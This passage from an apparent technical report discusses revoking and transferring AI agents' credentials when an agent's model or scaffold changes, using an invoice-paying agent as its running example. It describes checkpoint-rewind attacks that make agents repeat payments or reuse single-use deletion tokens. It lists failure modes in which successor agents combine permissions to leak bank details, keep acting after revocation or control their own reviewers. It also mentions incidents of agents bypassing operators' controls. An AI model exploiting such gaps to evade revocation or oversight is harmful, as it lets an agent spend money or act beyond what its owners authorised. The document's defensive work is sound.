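Here, reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace their authority to a trusted source, and the minus sign removes those that still can without the link. In the example, no agent loses access. A system that revoked everything below the invoice agent would wrongly cut off both the helper and the translator. If the expenses agent didn't exist, both should lose access, but a system that could see only the company's own agents would leave the translator's access in place.

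When several links end together, the system has to remove all of them before working out who still has a source. If the company retires both agents at once and the system considers each withdrawal separately, the helper still has the other source in each calculation, so the system revokes nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested their rule on 500 recorded LangGraph runs (25 combinations of workflow and input, each run 20 times). It preserved access in all 320 cases where revoking everything below the link would have cut off a shared agent that still had authority. Under the rule, one remaining source of authority is enough to keep access, so it doesn't suit an action that needs two approvals. *VERA* also doesn't cover how notice of a revocation reaches each service.

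A surviving helper may still have unfinished tasks from the retired agent. Zhu and Wang would let the helper continue only after the system has explicitly moved its work to the remaining source of authority, and only if that source is sufficient on its own. Without this step, the helper could finish the invoice agent's work with access granted for expenses.

### Work already past the check

Revocation can also come too late for a request that has passed its permission check but hasn't yet taken effect. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) demonstrated this with Kafka, software that stores and passes messages between programs. A test paused a write request just after Kafka had authorised it. When the request resumed, after every server had removed the permission, Kafka still stored the message.

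Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three conditions:

- **Future-use closure:** nobody can get new authorisation from the old grant.
- **Effect closure:** nothing authorised earlier can still cause an effect that the owner's rules reject.
- **Quiescence:** all the work has stopped.

In the Kafka test, the servers had blocked new use of the revoked permission, but earlier requests could still take effect. Santos-Grueiro's remedy, Effect Fence, blocks new use and waits for earlier requests to finish before it reports that revocation is complete. This prevented late effects for the type of write tested, on one version of Kafka, without blocking unrelated requests.

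Effect closure doesn't require all work to stop. For example, an agent may have permission to merge a reviewed change into a program on GitHub. GitHub's interface can tie the merge to the exact version somebody reviewed, so it is safe to let the merge finish. The MCP tool Santos-Grueiro tested had no such option, and in a controlled run it merged a different version from the one reviewed.

Model B's one-payment tokens would have a similar effect. The company's proxy could also check the grant again just before sending a payment. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) explains that an earlier check may not be enough because an agent can make a lasting change based on an outdated approval or an outdated view of a web page.

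The study of closure covers six paths through four products, which Santos-Grueiro chose for variety. It shows that these failures are possible, but not how common they are.

### Cutting off access or letting work finish

An immediate cut-off limits what a compromised agent can do, but it can leave ordinary work half done, such as an invoice that the old agent has paid but not yet marked as paid.

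The company should decide which risk matters more based on why it is revoking access. If somebody has stolen the payments key or hijacked the agent, the company should cut off all access immediately and repair the records by hand. In a planned replacement there is no such emergency, so the company can stop giving the old agent new invoices, let it finish the current ones and revoke its access after, say, ten minutes.

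The company can also revoke permissions one at a time. It could cancel the payments key first and leave the database key active for ten minutes so the old agent can mark completed payments. A hijacked agent could misuse the database key in that time, so this approach suits a planned replacement better than a response to an attack. The deadline has to be fixed, because otherwise the old agent would keep its access if a task never finished.

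Pausing the agent isn't always a safe compromise. Khan found that both versions of LangGraph could repeat an action when a run resumed after an approval pause. Before resuming an old run, the company should check that each payment has its own reference number and that the payments service refuses to pay the same reference twice.

If the company can't tell whether a payment went through before the cut-off, it should record the outcome as unknown, along with the grant the request was made under, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends.

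### Testing that the old credentials fail

A message saying "revoked" is weak evidence that a credential has stopped working. Under the IETF's standard, an authorisation server also reports success when it receives a token it doesn't recognise, so somebody who pastes the wrong token gets the same reply. To confirm that the old credentials no longer work, the company has to try them.

Testing should start before the revocation. For each credential, a person chooses a harmless call and confirms that it works. Otherwise, a later failure might only mean that the test had the wrong address. After the revocation, the same person repeats the calls, using the old secrets directly and keeping them away from any model.

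| Old access | How to end it | Test that should now fail |
|---|---|---|
| Framework X's vault login | Remove it from the vault | Fetch a dummy secret |
| Mailbox refresh token | Revoke it at the authorisation server | Request a new access token |
| Last mailbox access token | Revoke it if the server can, or let it expire | Read a test message, once a minute until 12:59 |
| Order-database key | Cancel it at the database | Read a test order |
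| Payments key | Cancel it at the payments service | Request the day's payment total |
| Supplier portal password | Change it and close open sessions | Log in with the old password, then try an old session |

The type of error also matters. An invalid-token error is the expected result, but an insufficient-scope error means the service still accepts the token and may allow other actions. If the refresh token still works, testing it creates a new access token, which the company also has to revoke.

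These calls don't test whether work the old agent had already queued will still run. To check that, the tester can have the old agent schedule a harmless email to a staff address before the revocation, for delivery ten minutes after it. If the email arrives, the company's queue is still carrying out the old agent's instructions. Zhu and Wang ran similar tests with delayed actions, but without outside services. The action still took effect in the two runs where they only cancelled the agent, and in one where they ended its authority without adding a block at the destination. It failed in the two runs where they ended its authority and added the block.

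Zhu and Wang also allow three test results: stopped, still active or indeterminate. If the payments service doesn't reply, the result is indeterminate and the company has to repeat the test. The company should also set an alert for any later use of the old credentials and keep it running past the next month-end, when a forgotten monthly job could try to use them.

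## Handing over authority, running both systems and rolling back

A company can get the handover wrong even if it writes a good grant for model B and revokes everything model A held. Both models can pay invoices if model B starts before model A stops, and no invoices are paid in the gap if model A stops first. If model B performs badly, the company will want to bring model A back without restoring the access it has just revoked.

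### Reissuing, copying and renewing

Reissuance means giving the successor new credentials because somebody responsible for the resource has made a new decision. A developer who pastes the old payments key into framework Y is copying it, so two systems hold the same secret and cancelling it stops both. A scaffold that exchanges its refresh token for a new access token is renewing a credential, which still depends on the decision that somebody in accounts made for model A.

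A new secret is therefore not evidence that anyone has made a new decision. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), certificates record the result of a check run on secure hardware. If the hardware's maker stops trusting the firmware involved, the operator has to rerun the check on the repaired machine to get a new certificate.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway that holds customers' credentials for model providers. When the gateway's process restarts, even with exactly the same code, the new process has new private keys and an empty credential store, and it can't use an account until the owner uploads the credential again.

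Other designs leave more to the operator. Under *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure version of MCP, an agent that changes significantly keeps its identity code, and the operator updates its registry entry. Its old credentials may or may not be replaced.

### The order of a migration

For a planned replacement, the company can work in this order:

1. **Register the successor.** Before any credentials exist, Surapani and colleagues would record the agent's owner, purpose, permitted tools, risk class and logging requirements. They add details that an ordinary program wouldn't need, such as its model, memory stores, right to start helpers and thresholds for human approval.
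2. **Test it without live authority.** Model B works on copies of the company's systems, with credentials that open only the copies.
3. **Issue its credentials.** The manager signs the new grant, and the company creates credentials that stay inactive for now.
4. **Cut over.** Cutover is the moment at which authority passes from predecessor to successor.
5. **Retire the predecessor.** Model A finishes what it has started, and the company revokes its access.
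6. **Confirm.** Somebody checks that the new credentials work, the old ones fail and no invoice has been paid twice or missed.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) suggests a similar order for privately hosted models. The parties approve the new version, the system releases that version's key after attestation, and the old version's authority ends at a time coordinated with its outstanding requests. The paper proposes this as future work and gives no test results.

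Step 5 is easy to skip because the old agent looks finished once it stops receiving work. In the gateway design, new requests go to the new process while the old one completes its existing requests. But taking the old process out of the schedule doesn't erase it or revoke the provider's credential.

### The 4,000 euros already spent

Suppose the company cuts over at noon, and the manager ignores the narrower grant and keeps the cap of 10,000 euros a day. Model A has already paid out 4,000 euros that morning.

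| Handover | Spent by noon | Model A can still spend | Model B can spend | Most the company can lose that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New key with a full cap, old key still works | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| New key with a full cap, old key revoked | 4,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| New key with the remainder, old key revoked | 4,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

Copying the grant raises the day's limit from 10,000 to 14,000 euros, even if the company revokes the old key promptly. Transferring only the unspent remainder avoids the increase.

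An extra 4,000 euros on one day a year may not matter much. It matters more if an agent can trigger its own replacement, because each new version would start with a full budget.

### Separating the code from its authority

In October 2026, Zhu and Wang published a protocol for authorization succession, their term for dividing a grant among all the running versions of an agent. They designed it for self-modifying agents, which edit their own code, try out variants and may keep several running. Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope decides whether one changed agent may keep its grant, and Zhu and Wang's protocol starts after that decision.

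Their protocol keeps three records apart:

- The **body** is what the agent consists of. The working version identifies it by a hash of eight fields, including the code, the route to the model, the skills, the memory policy and the enforcement settings.
- A **generation** is one authorised lifetime of a body. It has a number that nobody can reuse, a single parent, and a link to the original grant.
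- The **allocation** is what this generation may do and how much it may spend.

If somebody starts a second copy of model A from a backup of its folder, checking the files won't show which copy is which, because the files are identical. The company authorised only one of the copies, and the other doesn't gain authority by having the same code.

A ledger outside the agents holds these records, and a broker (the enforcement point) checks every action against them.

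### One replacement, step by step

Let model A in framework X be generation 7, with 4,000 of its 10,000 euros spent.

1. **Proposal.** The ledger registers model B in framework Y as generation 8, with generation 7 as its parent. Generation 8 can't act yet.
2. **Evidence.** A certifier approves this exact generation. The certifier must answer to a different controlling party from whoever proposed it.
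3. **Reservation.** The ledger works out that 6,000 euros remain and reserves them for generation 8. In the working version, generation 7 can't start new payments while the reservation stands, so it can't spend money that the ledger has already promised.
4. **Commit.** In a single transaction, the ledger repeats its checks, permanently bars generation 7 from new actions and activates generation 8. Zhu and Wang call this barring "fencing". At no point are both generations active, or neither.
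5. **Use.** For each action, the broker checks that the generation is active, that nobody has revoked an ancestor, and that the allocation covers the action and its cost. It deducts the cost in the same transaction. If generation 8 repeats an identical request under the same request number, it gets the original receipt and pays nothing more. The broker rejects a different request under that number.

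These steps continue an existing grant, but the invoice company's old grants have lapsed and its manager is writing new ones. Zhu and Wang call this an independent re-root, and it starts with nothing spent. Their ceiling for the whole population of agents limits what active agents can still spend, but doesn't count what earlier agents spent. A new grant of 10,000 euros at noon would therefore pass their checks and, with the 4,000 already spent, allow 14,000 that day. To prevent this, the manager has to set the new grant's limit for the first day at 6,000 euros.

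The protocol's budgets also last for the life of a grant and never refill, so the company would have to keep its daily count separately or issue a new grant every morning.

### Six failures that separate approvals miss

A company can lose control of a group of successors even if it approves each one individually and finds nothing wrong with any of them. Zhu and Wang list six ways this can happen. The examples here apply them to the invoice agent.

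| Failure | Why each check passes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated siblings | Two new versions each stay under a cap of 10,000 euros | Together they can spend 20,000 |
| Spliced permissions | One version may read bank details, and another may write to outside addresses | They cooperate and send the bank details out |
| Leak after revocation | A helper was offline when the company revoked its parent, and its own record still looks valid | The helper comes back and carries on working |
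| Two active versions | The new version starts, and a crash delays the command that stops the old one | Both pay invoices |
| Replayed rollback | A restored version matches its old hash and its old approval | It spends a used budget again or acts under a revoked grant |
| Self-certification | Several reviewers approve the new version | The new version controls all of the reviewers |

Zhu and Wang compared their protocol with simpler rules on 32 cases. A rule that checked each version against a fixed ceiling decided 29 correctly, missing the copied sibling budget and two cases involving inherited authority. A rule that accepted only identical code blocked all 18 violations but also all 14 harmless changes. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote simplified versions of the competing rules, so the scores don't rank real products. But the results suggest that approving each version individually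 works well for a company that only runs one version at a time.

### Forks, and cuts that reach every descendant

In a fork, two or more children replace one parent generation and divide its remaining allocation. The ledger fences the parent in the same transaction, so the parent can't keep a share.

A cut revokes a generation and everything that got authority from that generation. Each generation's record lists all its ancestors. When the company cuts a generation, the ledger adds it to a permanent list, and the broker refuses any generation with an ancestor on that list. Nobody has to find or notify the descendants. If a helper has been offline for a week, the broker refuses it the next time it tries to act.

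*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends checking authority at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry.

Cutting a generation has much wider effects than fencing it. Fencing generation 7 at the handover leaves generation 8 working. If the company later discovers that generation 7's grant was obtained by fraud and cuts generation 7, generation 8 stops too. Deleting the parent's name from generation 8's record wouldn't help. The company would need a new grant from an independent source, and the protocol accepts one only when no generation in the population is active.

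### The guarantees and their assumptions

The central guarantee in Zhu and Wang's protocol is that, for each grant and each kind of budget,

spent so far + unspent budgets of all active generations ≤ original grant

After the noon handover, this is 4,000 + 6,000 ≤ 10,000. Zhu and Wang also prove that:

- a fork can't increase the total
- a cut blocks new actions by every dependent descendant
- old and new generations never hold the transferred authority at the same time
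- a restored version can't reuse its old approvals
- no version can activate itself on its own evidence.

The proofs depend on ten assumptions. The most demanding are that every covered action passes through the broker, that the ledger registers every descendant, that nobody can forge or reverse the ledger's records, and that the broker's description of an action omits nothing relevant. The invoice company would violate the first of these if it left a working database key in an old error log.

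Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 32 registered decisions, 14 to allow and 18 to deny. Twenty-four covered harmless and harmful changes to six parts of an agent, such as its code or its model route, and eight covered events such as forks and rollbacks. All 32 matched the expected result. Each was also run through two interfaces, and all 64 replays were correct. Zhu and Wang then killed the program at 16 points during a handover. It recovered correctly every time, 12 times to the state before the handover and four times to the state after it.

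These results show that the program follows its rules in the cases its designers chose, but not how often real handovers fail or how much delay the protocol would add. Both interfaces used the same ledger, so the 64 replays aren't 64 independent tests. The ledger was a file on one computer, and the program didn't verify who was calling it. The crash tests didn't cover an outside service that carries out a payment and then fails to reply.

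Zhu and Wang connected the protocol to two public systems for evolving agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. They created and restarted a descendant in OurArk. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, they made one prepared edit but did not run the full self-modification process. In both cases, the broker accepted the successor and rejected the predecessor.

The invoice agent doesn't rewrite itself, so it will rarely have a long line of descendants. Four of the ideas still apply to an ordinary upgrade: each version has its own identity, only what remains of a limit carries over, authority switches in one step, and a rollback requires new authorisation. The rule on evidence is also useful because it would stop the team that built the new agent from approving it alone.

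### Running both systems for a trial

The company may want to compare the two agents on real work before it retires model A. In the safest version, model B receives the same invoices and proposes payments, but only model A can pay. This shows where their decisions differ without letting model B spend any money. It doesn't show how model B handles a real payment that fails.

The company can then divide the 6,000 euros that remain at noon, giving 5,000 to model A and 1,000 to model B. The day's limit stays at 10,000 euros. This split is a fork in Zhu and Wang's protocol, so even model A needs a new generation number, though it hasn't changed.

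Zhu and Wang's working version also doesn't let two active generations hold the same permission, so the original grant would need separate permissions for paying, say, 20 trial suppliers and for paying everyone else. That split is sensible anyway, because it stops both agents from paying the same invoice. But the rule would also mean that only one agent could read the order database. The general model can count several holders of one permission, but Zhu and Wang haven't built that part.

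Splitting the money can leave some of it unusable. Suppose model A has 3,000 euros left at the end of the trial and model B has 700. The protocol can't merge them, so model B can spend only its 700 or wait for a new grant. With a daily cap, the company can avoid the problem by ending the trial at the close of the day.

A shared counter would avoid leaving money unused in one agent's budget, but a faulty agent could then spend money the other needs. The counter also has to reserve money before each payment, because if it only checks the balance, both agents could see the same 500 euros and both spend them. Zhang's runtime, Agent libOS, reserves the most an action could use and corrects the count after the action runs. If the outcome is uncertain and no better measurement exists, it charges the full reserved amount.

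The surrounding infrastructure should keep the count, not the agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this, and lets an agent pass on a smaller limit but never a larger one. Its limits also cover things other than money, such as the number of irreversible actions. The invoice company could use one to restrict how many emails model B sends to suppliers during the trial.

Some upgrade methods keep one identity for both versions. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) describes upgrading a robot's grasping skill from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 without changing the robot's identity hash or invalidating its operator's certificate. This reduces administrative work when the skill's permissions don't change. In the invoice trial, separate identities are more useful because they let the company's proxy record each payment against the right agent.

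### Returning to an old version

Suppose model B took over the full 6,000 euros at noon. By three o'clock it has spent 1,500 euros and is matching invoices badly, so the company wants model A back.

The quickest method is to reactivate the old payments key. But the payments service has counted only model A's 4,000 euros against that key, so model A could spend another 6,000. This would effectively raise the day's limit to 11,500 euros. Any forgotten copies of the key would also work again.

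In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the restored agent has the same body as generation 7 but becomes generation 9, with new evidence, a new authorisation and the remaining 4,500 euros. If the company has cut generation 7, it cannot restore the agent this way, and model A needs an independent grant before it can return.

All this takes time, and the company will probably be in a hurry. It can prepare by keeping the old software and its test results, and by naming somebody who can approve a return to that software at short notice. The approval can't be given in advance, because it must identify the exact new generation and the amount that remains.

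### What a checkpoint brings back

Frameworks can also return an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Developers use checkpoints to recover from crashes or try a different approach. Restoring one resets what the agent remembers but doesn't undo anything it did in other systems.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates two resulting attacks. In the first, an agent sends 500 dollars to Bob under a random reference number. Bob's service for confirming receipts then sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob again. Banks often detect repeated requests by their reference number, but the model generates a different one, so the bank treats the second payment as new.

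In the second attack, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the token and directs it to delete a different customer's data. If the service checks only the token's signature, it accepts the token again.

Zheng and colleagues tested both attacks with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, on simulated services. All ten restores produced a duplicate action, compared with none in ten runs without a restore. Services that kept no record of used tokens accepted a reused one in both attempts, while services with a record rejected every attempt. The samples are small and cover one model, but the cause isn't specific to that model. The service can't recognise a repeated request if the agent words it differently. Restoring a credential store can cause the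 same problem. Zheng and colleagues cite a report that a single-use token in HashiCorp's Vault reappeared after somebody restored a snapshot.

Their proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, is a proxy that keeps a record, outside the agent, of every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the record. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the proxy returns the earlier reply without repeating the action. If the meaning differs, the proxy blocks the request until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled.

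Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also make a company lose track of a credential. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a new cloud key and fails before recording it. After the restore, the agent requests another key and manages only that one. The first key still works, but nobody knows about it. If this happened while the company was reissuing model B's credentials, the unknown key wouldn't be on any list of keys to revoke.

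Saving the checkpoint at a different moment doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint. Recovery repeated or skipped an action in 90 workflows when the action came first, and in 93 when the checkpoint came first. These rates apply only when a failure falls in that gap. In 1,735 runs of more ordinary tasks, the researchers found an unrecorded outside effect in only 2.3%, partly because few of those tasks made lasting changes in outside services.

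*Resume Means Resume* (2026) goes further than Zheng and colleagues by formally specifying what should happen when a framework resumes a run. It measures five frameworks against the specification and provides a fix for the component that saves checkpoints.

When somebody starts a new process from a checkpoint, Zhang's Agent libOS runtime compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops any that were revoked, have expired or allowed only a limited number of uses. This keeps the new process from regaining those permissions, but it can't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

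For the invoice agent, ordinary code should derive each payment reference from the supplier and invoice number, so that the reference stays the same whichever model runs and however often the agent restarts. The payments service, or the company's proxy, can then refuse a second payment under that reference.

### Atomic cutover and availability

An atomic cutover happens completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the system has to stop work whenever it can't confirm which agent holds authority. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the old agent can't start new actions while a reservation is in place, and neither agent can act if the broker can't reach the ledger. The protocol doesn't guarantee a limit on how long these pauses last.

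How much a pause during the handover matters depends on the work. Suppliers won't notice if an invoice waits for ten minutes. An agent that blocks fraudulent card payments can't stop for ten minutes without letting some through, so its owner might accept a short overlap in which both versions can block payments but neither can release them. Two agents reading the same orders during a handover also do little harm if the company trusts both with the data.

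The invoice company can't switch its mail, database and payments credentials all at once, because the three services have no shared transaction. If a proxy holds the credentials, the company can instead change one setting that determines which agent's requests the proxy accepts. Payments the proxy has already sent will still go through, and its records should attribute them to model A.

Without such a proxy, the company can use simpler measures.

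| What the service can't do | Simpler measure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from one key to another in one step | Revoke the old key before activating the new one | No payments in between |
| Share one limit between two keys | Lower the old key's cap to the 4,000 euros already spent, and give the new key 6,000 | Somebody has to raise the new cap the next day |
| Change a cap during the day | Cut over after the day's last payment | A planned change has to wait until evening |
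| Recognise a repeated payment | Check a list of paid invoices, kept outside the agent, before each payment | A lost reply still needs a manual check |
| Remember which approvals an agent has used | Have a clerk release each payment during the handover | It takes up the clerk's time |

The company should lower the old key's cap before activating the new key, because while both keys have their full caps, their combined daily limit is 20,000 euros. If the handover stalls with neither key working, a clerk can pay urgent invoices by hand, as long as they add them to the list of paid invoices before either agent restarts.

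## Who must act when a model or scaffold changes

A company can plan a handover only if someone there knows about the change in time. This is easy for the move to model B and framework Y, because the company made the decision itself. But a model provider or software supplier can also initiate a change, and it may not know what the agent's keys allow.

### What each party can know and enforce

Six parties have some influence over an agent's access when its model or scaffold changes.

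| Party | What it can know about a change | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Every change to the weights, filters and default settings | Which versions stay available, and whether a retired name fails or leads to a newer model |
| Builder of the agent | Every change to the scaffold, and which model the scaffold requests | Checks in the scaffold's code, and whether an update or import keeps old approvals |
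| Deploying company | The job, the grant and the credentials, but a provider's change only through a notice or its own checks | Suspending or narrowing the grant, and replacing or revoking credentials |
| Cloud platform | New processes and software images, but the model only if it hosts that too | Whether a new version gets a new identity, and where its credentials work |
| Service that accepts the credential | The token and each request, but nothing about the model unless somebody reports it | Spending caps, permitted recipients, expiry, and refusal of any call |
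| User who consented | What they meant to allow | Withdrawing consent or refusing to renew it |

The deploying company has to decide what access the agent should have when the model changes, because it deals with both the model developer and the payments service. The developer knows about a new version first but can't cancel the payments key. The payments service can refuse the key at any time but normally doesn't know about the new version.

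One organisation often has several of these roles. The invoice company's developers assembled their agent from framework Y, so the company is both builder and deployer. When a customer buys a product such as Drift, the supplier chooses the model, runs the scaffold and stores the customer's token. The customer can reduce the connection's permissions or disconnect it, but may never learn that the model has changed.

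This split also affects investigations. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps and the customer has the access logs. If an unusual export follows an upgrade, the customer's logs show what left the system but not why the agent sent it. Parnes, an executive at a security vendor, advises companies to record which model each agent runs on.

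The user is the least able to judge a change. The person in accounts who approved the mailbox token can't test model B, and if asked for consent after every update, they would soon give it out of habit. The company should ask that person again when the change affects something they could reasonably care about, such as which provider receives the text of their mail.

### Deciding which changes are material

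A May 2026 international meeting on AI safety research in Singapore resulted in a research agenda, which came with separate guidance on managing agents. That guidance divides the duties for an agent's identity much as the table does. The agenda had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government safety institutes.

Model developers should "signal material changes to the model", such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or an increase in capability. These signals should trigger re-attestation, a fresh check of the evidence about what is running. Builders create the systems that issue the agent's credentials and let the agent prove who authorised it. Deployers manage the credentials from issue to revocation, including "re-attestation when agents or their underlying models change". Cloud platforms tie credentials to a trusted running environment,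 so a stolen credential doesn't work elsewhere. This list of roles omits the user and the service that accepts the credential.

The guidance also recommends that organisations decide "whether credentials expire, transfer, or require re-authorisation". That passage is about agents that keep running after the user session in which they were authorised, such as an invoice agent that keeps working after Maria logs off. But the same three choices arise when the model changes. The company might let read access transfer after a minor update, require a new authorisation for payments, and let any temporary token for the old version expire.

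Re-attestation can establish that model B is running, but somebody still has to make each of these choices, such as whether model B may pay invoices.

The guidance needs a threshold for what counts as a "material" change, but it gives only examples. A developer would probably judge a change by its own tests, without knowing what each customer's agent does. Suppose the developer reduces the default amount of reasoning to save money, and scores on general tests hardly move. The invoice agent might still stop comparing the bank details on an invoice with those on the supplier's record. The accounts manager would then consider the reduction material, even though the developer considered it minor.

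One solution is to set separate thresholds for reporting a change and for suspending access. The provider would report any change to the weights, filters or default settings without judging its importance. The company knows the job, so it would make that judgement by running its replay of old invoices, and would suspend payment access if the new version failed.

Reporting every change also has drawbacks. Providers may adjust their systems often, and customers who get daily notices will stop reading them. Some providers won't want competitors to see every adjustment. A reporting threshold is therefore hard to avoid, but it should be much lower than the threshold for suspending access. If notices came in a fixed format, the company's software could start the replay without anyone reading an email.

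### The NCCoE project

The US government's main project on agent identity has published little about model changes so far. Booth and colleagues wrote the project's draft concept paper for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. The paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026.

The paper consists mostly of questions about how to identify agents, authenticate them, authorise their actions, keep reliable logs and limit prompt injection. None mentions a new model or version. The closest are how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether authorisation policies can adapt "when an agent context changes". The paper's example of a changed context is an agent that gains new tools and resources.

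Another question is whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. A fixed identity that names model A would be out of date after the agent upgrades to another model.

Booth and colleagues propose a laboratory demonstration that leads to a practice guide. It would start with agents inside organisations, such as office assistants, security tools and software-development agents, and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. Two of the standards they list could help with a change of model:

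- SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) automates the creation, updating and removal of accounts across several systems. If the mail service, the database and the payments service all supported it, the company could retire framework X's accounts from one place.
- Next Generation Access Control supports policy changes that an event triggers. The arrival of a new model version could be such an event and switch off payment access, provided that somebody reports it.

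Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme and co-wrote the paper, said in a talk covered by Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that the NCCoE received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, but more of them preferred extensions. The NCCoE decided to cover consumer uses as well as those inside organisations. It has since published a summary of the comments.

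NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, draws on the same comments. It warns against shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad permissions, agents that run under a user's local account, and too much reliance on human approval. All of these make changing the model riskier, but the post doesn't discuss model changes. A reader's comment below the post comes closer to the subject, pointing out that after people authorise an agent, it may switch tools, delegate work or find another route to its goal.

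*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so a new model that attempts more than the old one gains no permissions by trying. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

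The NCCoE now calls the project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. By mid-November, the NCCoE listed the project as "Soliciting Comments" and was reviewing comments on a rolling basis, with no fixed deadline. The planned practice guide will include example systems and build details, so it could show how to handle an upgrade, but the concept paper doesn't commit the NCCoE to this.

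### Voluntary guidance and draft standards

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in other countries jointly recommend starting agents on low-risk tasks and expanding their autonomy only as security controls mature, according to Enterprise Security Tech. A company that switches to model B could apply this by returning the agent to low-risk tasks, although the controls may be as mature as they were the day before. The advice would fit a change of model better if it also made autonomy depend on tests of the agent.

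On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. They are meant to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers, which would also reduce the stray copies a successor might find. In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten practices for incidents in which agents bypass their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary and aimed at frontier developers during training and evaluation. One practice is to confirm containment before agents resume work. An ordinary company could do the same after an incident, but the practices weren't written for routine upgrades.

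An industry alliance in China recommends periodic reviews of the permissions of OpenClaw-type agents. A quarterly review would catch forgotten access, but an upgrade the day after a review could go unexamined for three months. The company therefore needs to review permissions whenever the model or scaffold changes, as well as on fixed dates.

The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, calls the underlying problem "identity drift". Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* explains that this occurs when an agent's capabilities evolve while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same. Kantara lists it with orphaned identities and dormant credentials as risks over a credential's life. The listing may at least prompt an auditor to ask about it.

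NIST also points to technical standards that a company could use to enforce its decision about a new model. With Rich Authorization Requests, an agent can request permission for something as specific as one payment to one supplier. Transaction Tokens, still under development, carry the limits of an authorisation along a chain of services and agents. AuthZEN gives enforcement points a common way to request decisions from a separate policy service. The invoice company could record the approved model version in that service, and every connected enforcement point would then follow the same rule. The company would still have to find out which version is running and decide whether to approve it.

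### Binding rules

Least privilege for agents is mostly a recommendation. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for a defined category of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and their providers must tell deployers about their capabilities and limits. The requirements don't apply yet, and an agent that pays invoices is probably outside the category.

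The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count, so this exception resembles a transition envelope. The assessment covers whether the system meets the Act's requirements, but the Act has no specific rule on what should happen to an agent's keys.

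For the invoice company, binding duties will come mainly from contracts. It could ask its model provider for 30 days' notice of a change, continued access to the old version for a month, and a promise that requests for a retired version will fail instead of going to another model. It could ask a supplier of ready-made agents to name the model in use and report any replacement. The payments service could require the company to report a new model before the agent makes further payments, much as Kadaboina would let a service choose which changes need new consent.

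A small customer probably can't negotiate such terms. It then depends on the provider's published policy, which the provider may be free to change.

### When the provider changes a hosted model

The hardest case for a deployer is a rented model that the provider replaces. The deployer's options depend on how the provider names and retires model versions.

| Provider's practice | What the company controls | What it should do |
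|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The date of the change, until the version retires | Name the exact version in the grant, and test its replacement early |
| Moving name, such as "latest" | Nothing about the date | Use it for trials or harmless work, and keep it away from payments |
| Retirement with requests failing | The choice of replacement | Test one before the deadline, and have a clerk ready to take over |
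| Retirement with requests redirected | Whether to accept the new model's actions | Refuse payments from any version that the grant doesn't name |
| Change with no new version name | Very little | Compare replies with saved ones, and seek a contractual promise of notice |

A fixed version is the best choice for an agent that can spend money, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stay the same, as Google's redirections showed. The redirection for Gemini 3.7 Flash was already in effect on the day it was announced, so a company that relied on announcements would have had no time to test. Many customers probably prefer redirection because it keeps their software running. For an agent with a payments key, a failed request is safer because somebody will notice it and choose the next model.

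The company's proxy can give similar protection by checking the version named in each reply before releasing a payment. But this check happens only after the new model has read the prompt. If the manager objects to the new model receiving the company's mail at all, the company must stop the request before it leaves, which requires knowing about the redirection in advance.

Notice is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. Google's two-week warning about a "latest" name may go to the developer who opened the account, who may have left the company or may have no authority over payments. Suppose instead that the notice arrives on 1 June at an address that both the developer and the accounts manager read, for a change on 15 June. The company could proceed like this:

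1. By 3 June, the developer finds the new model's exact version name and checks whether the provider already offers it for testing.
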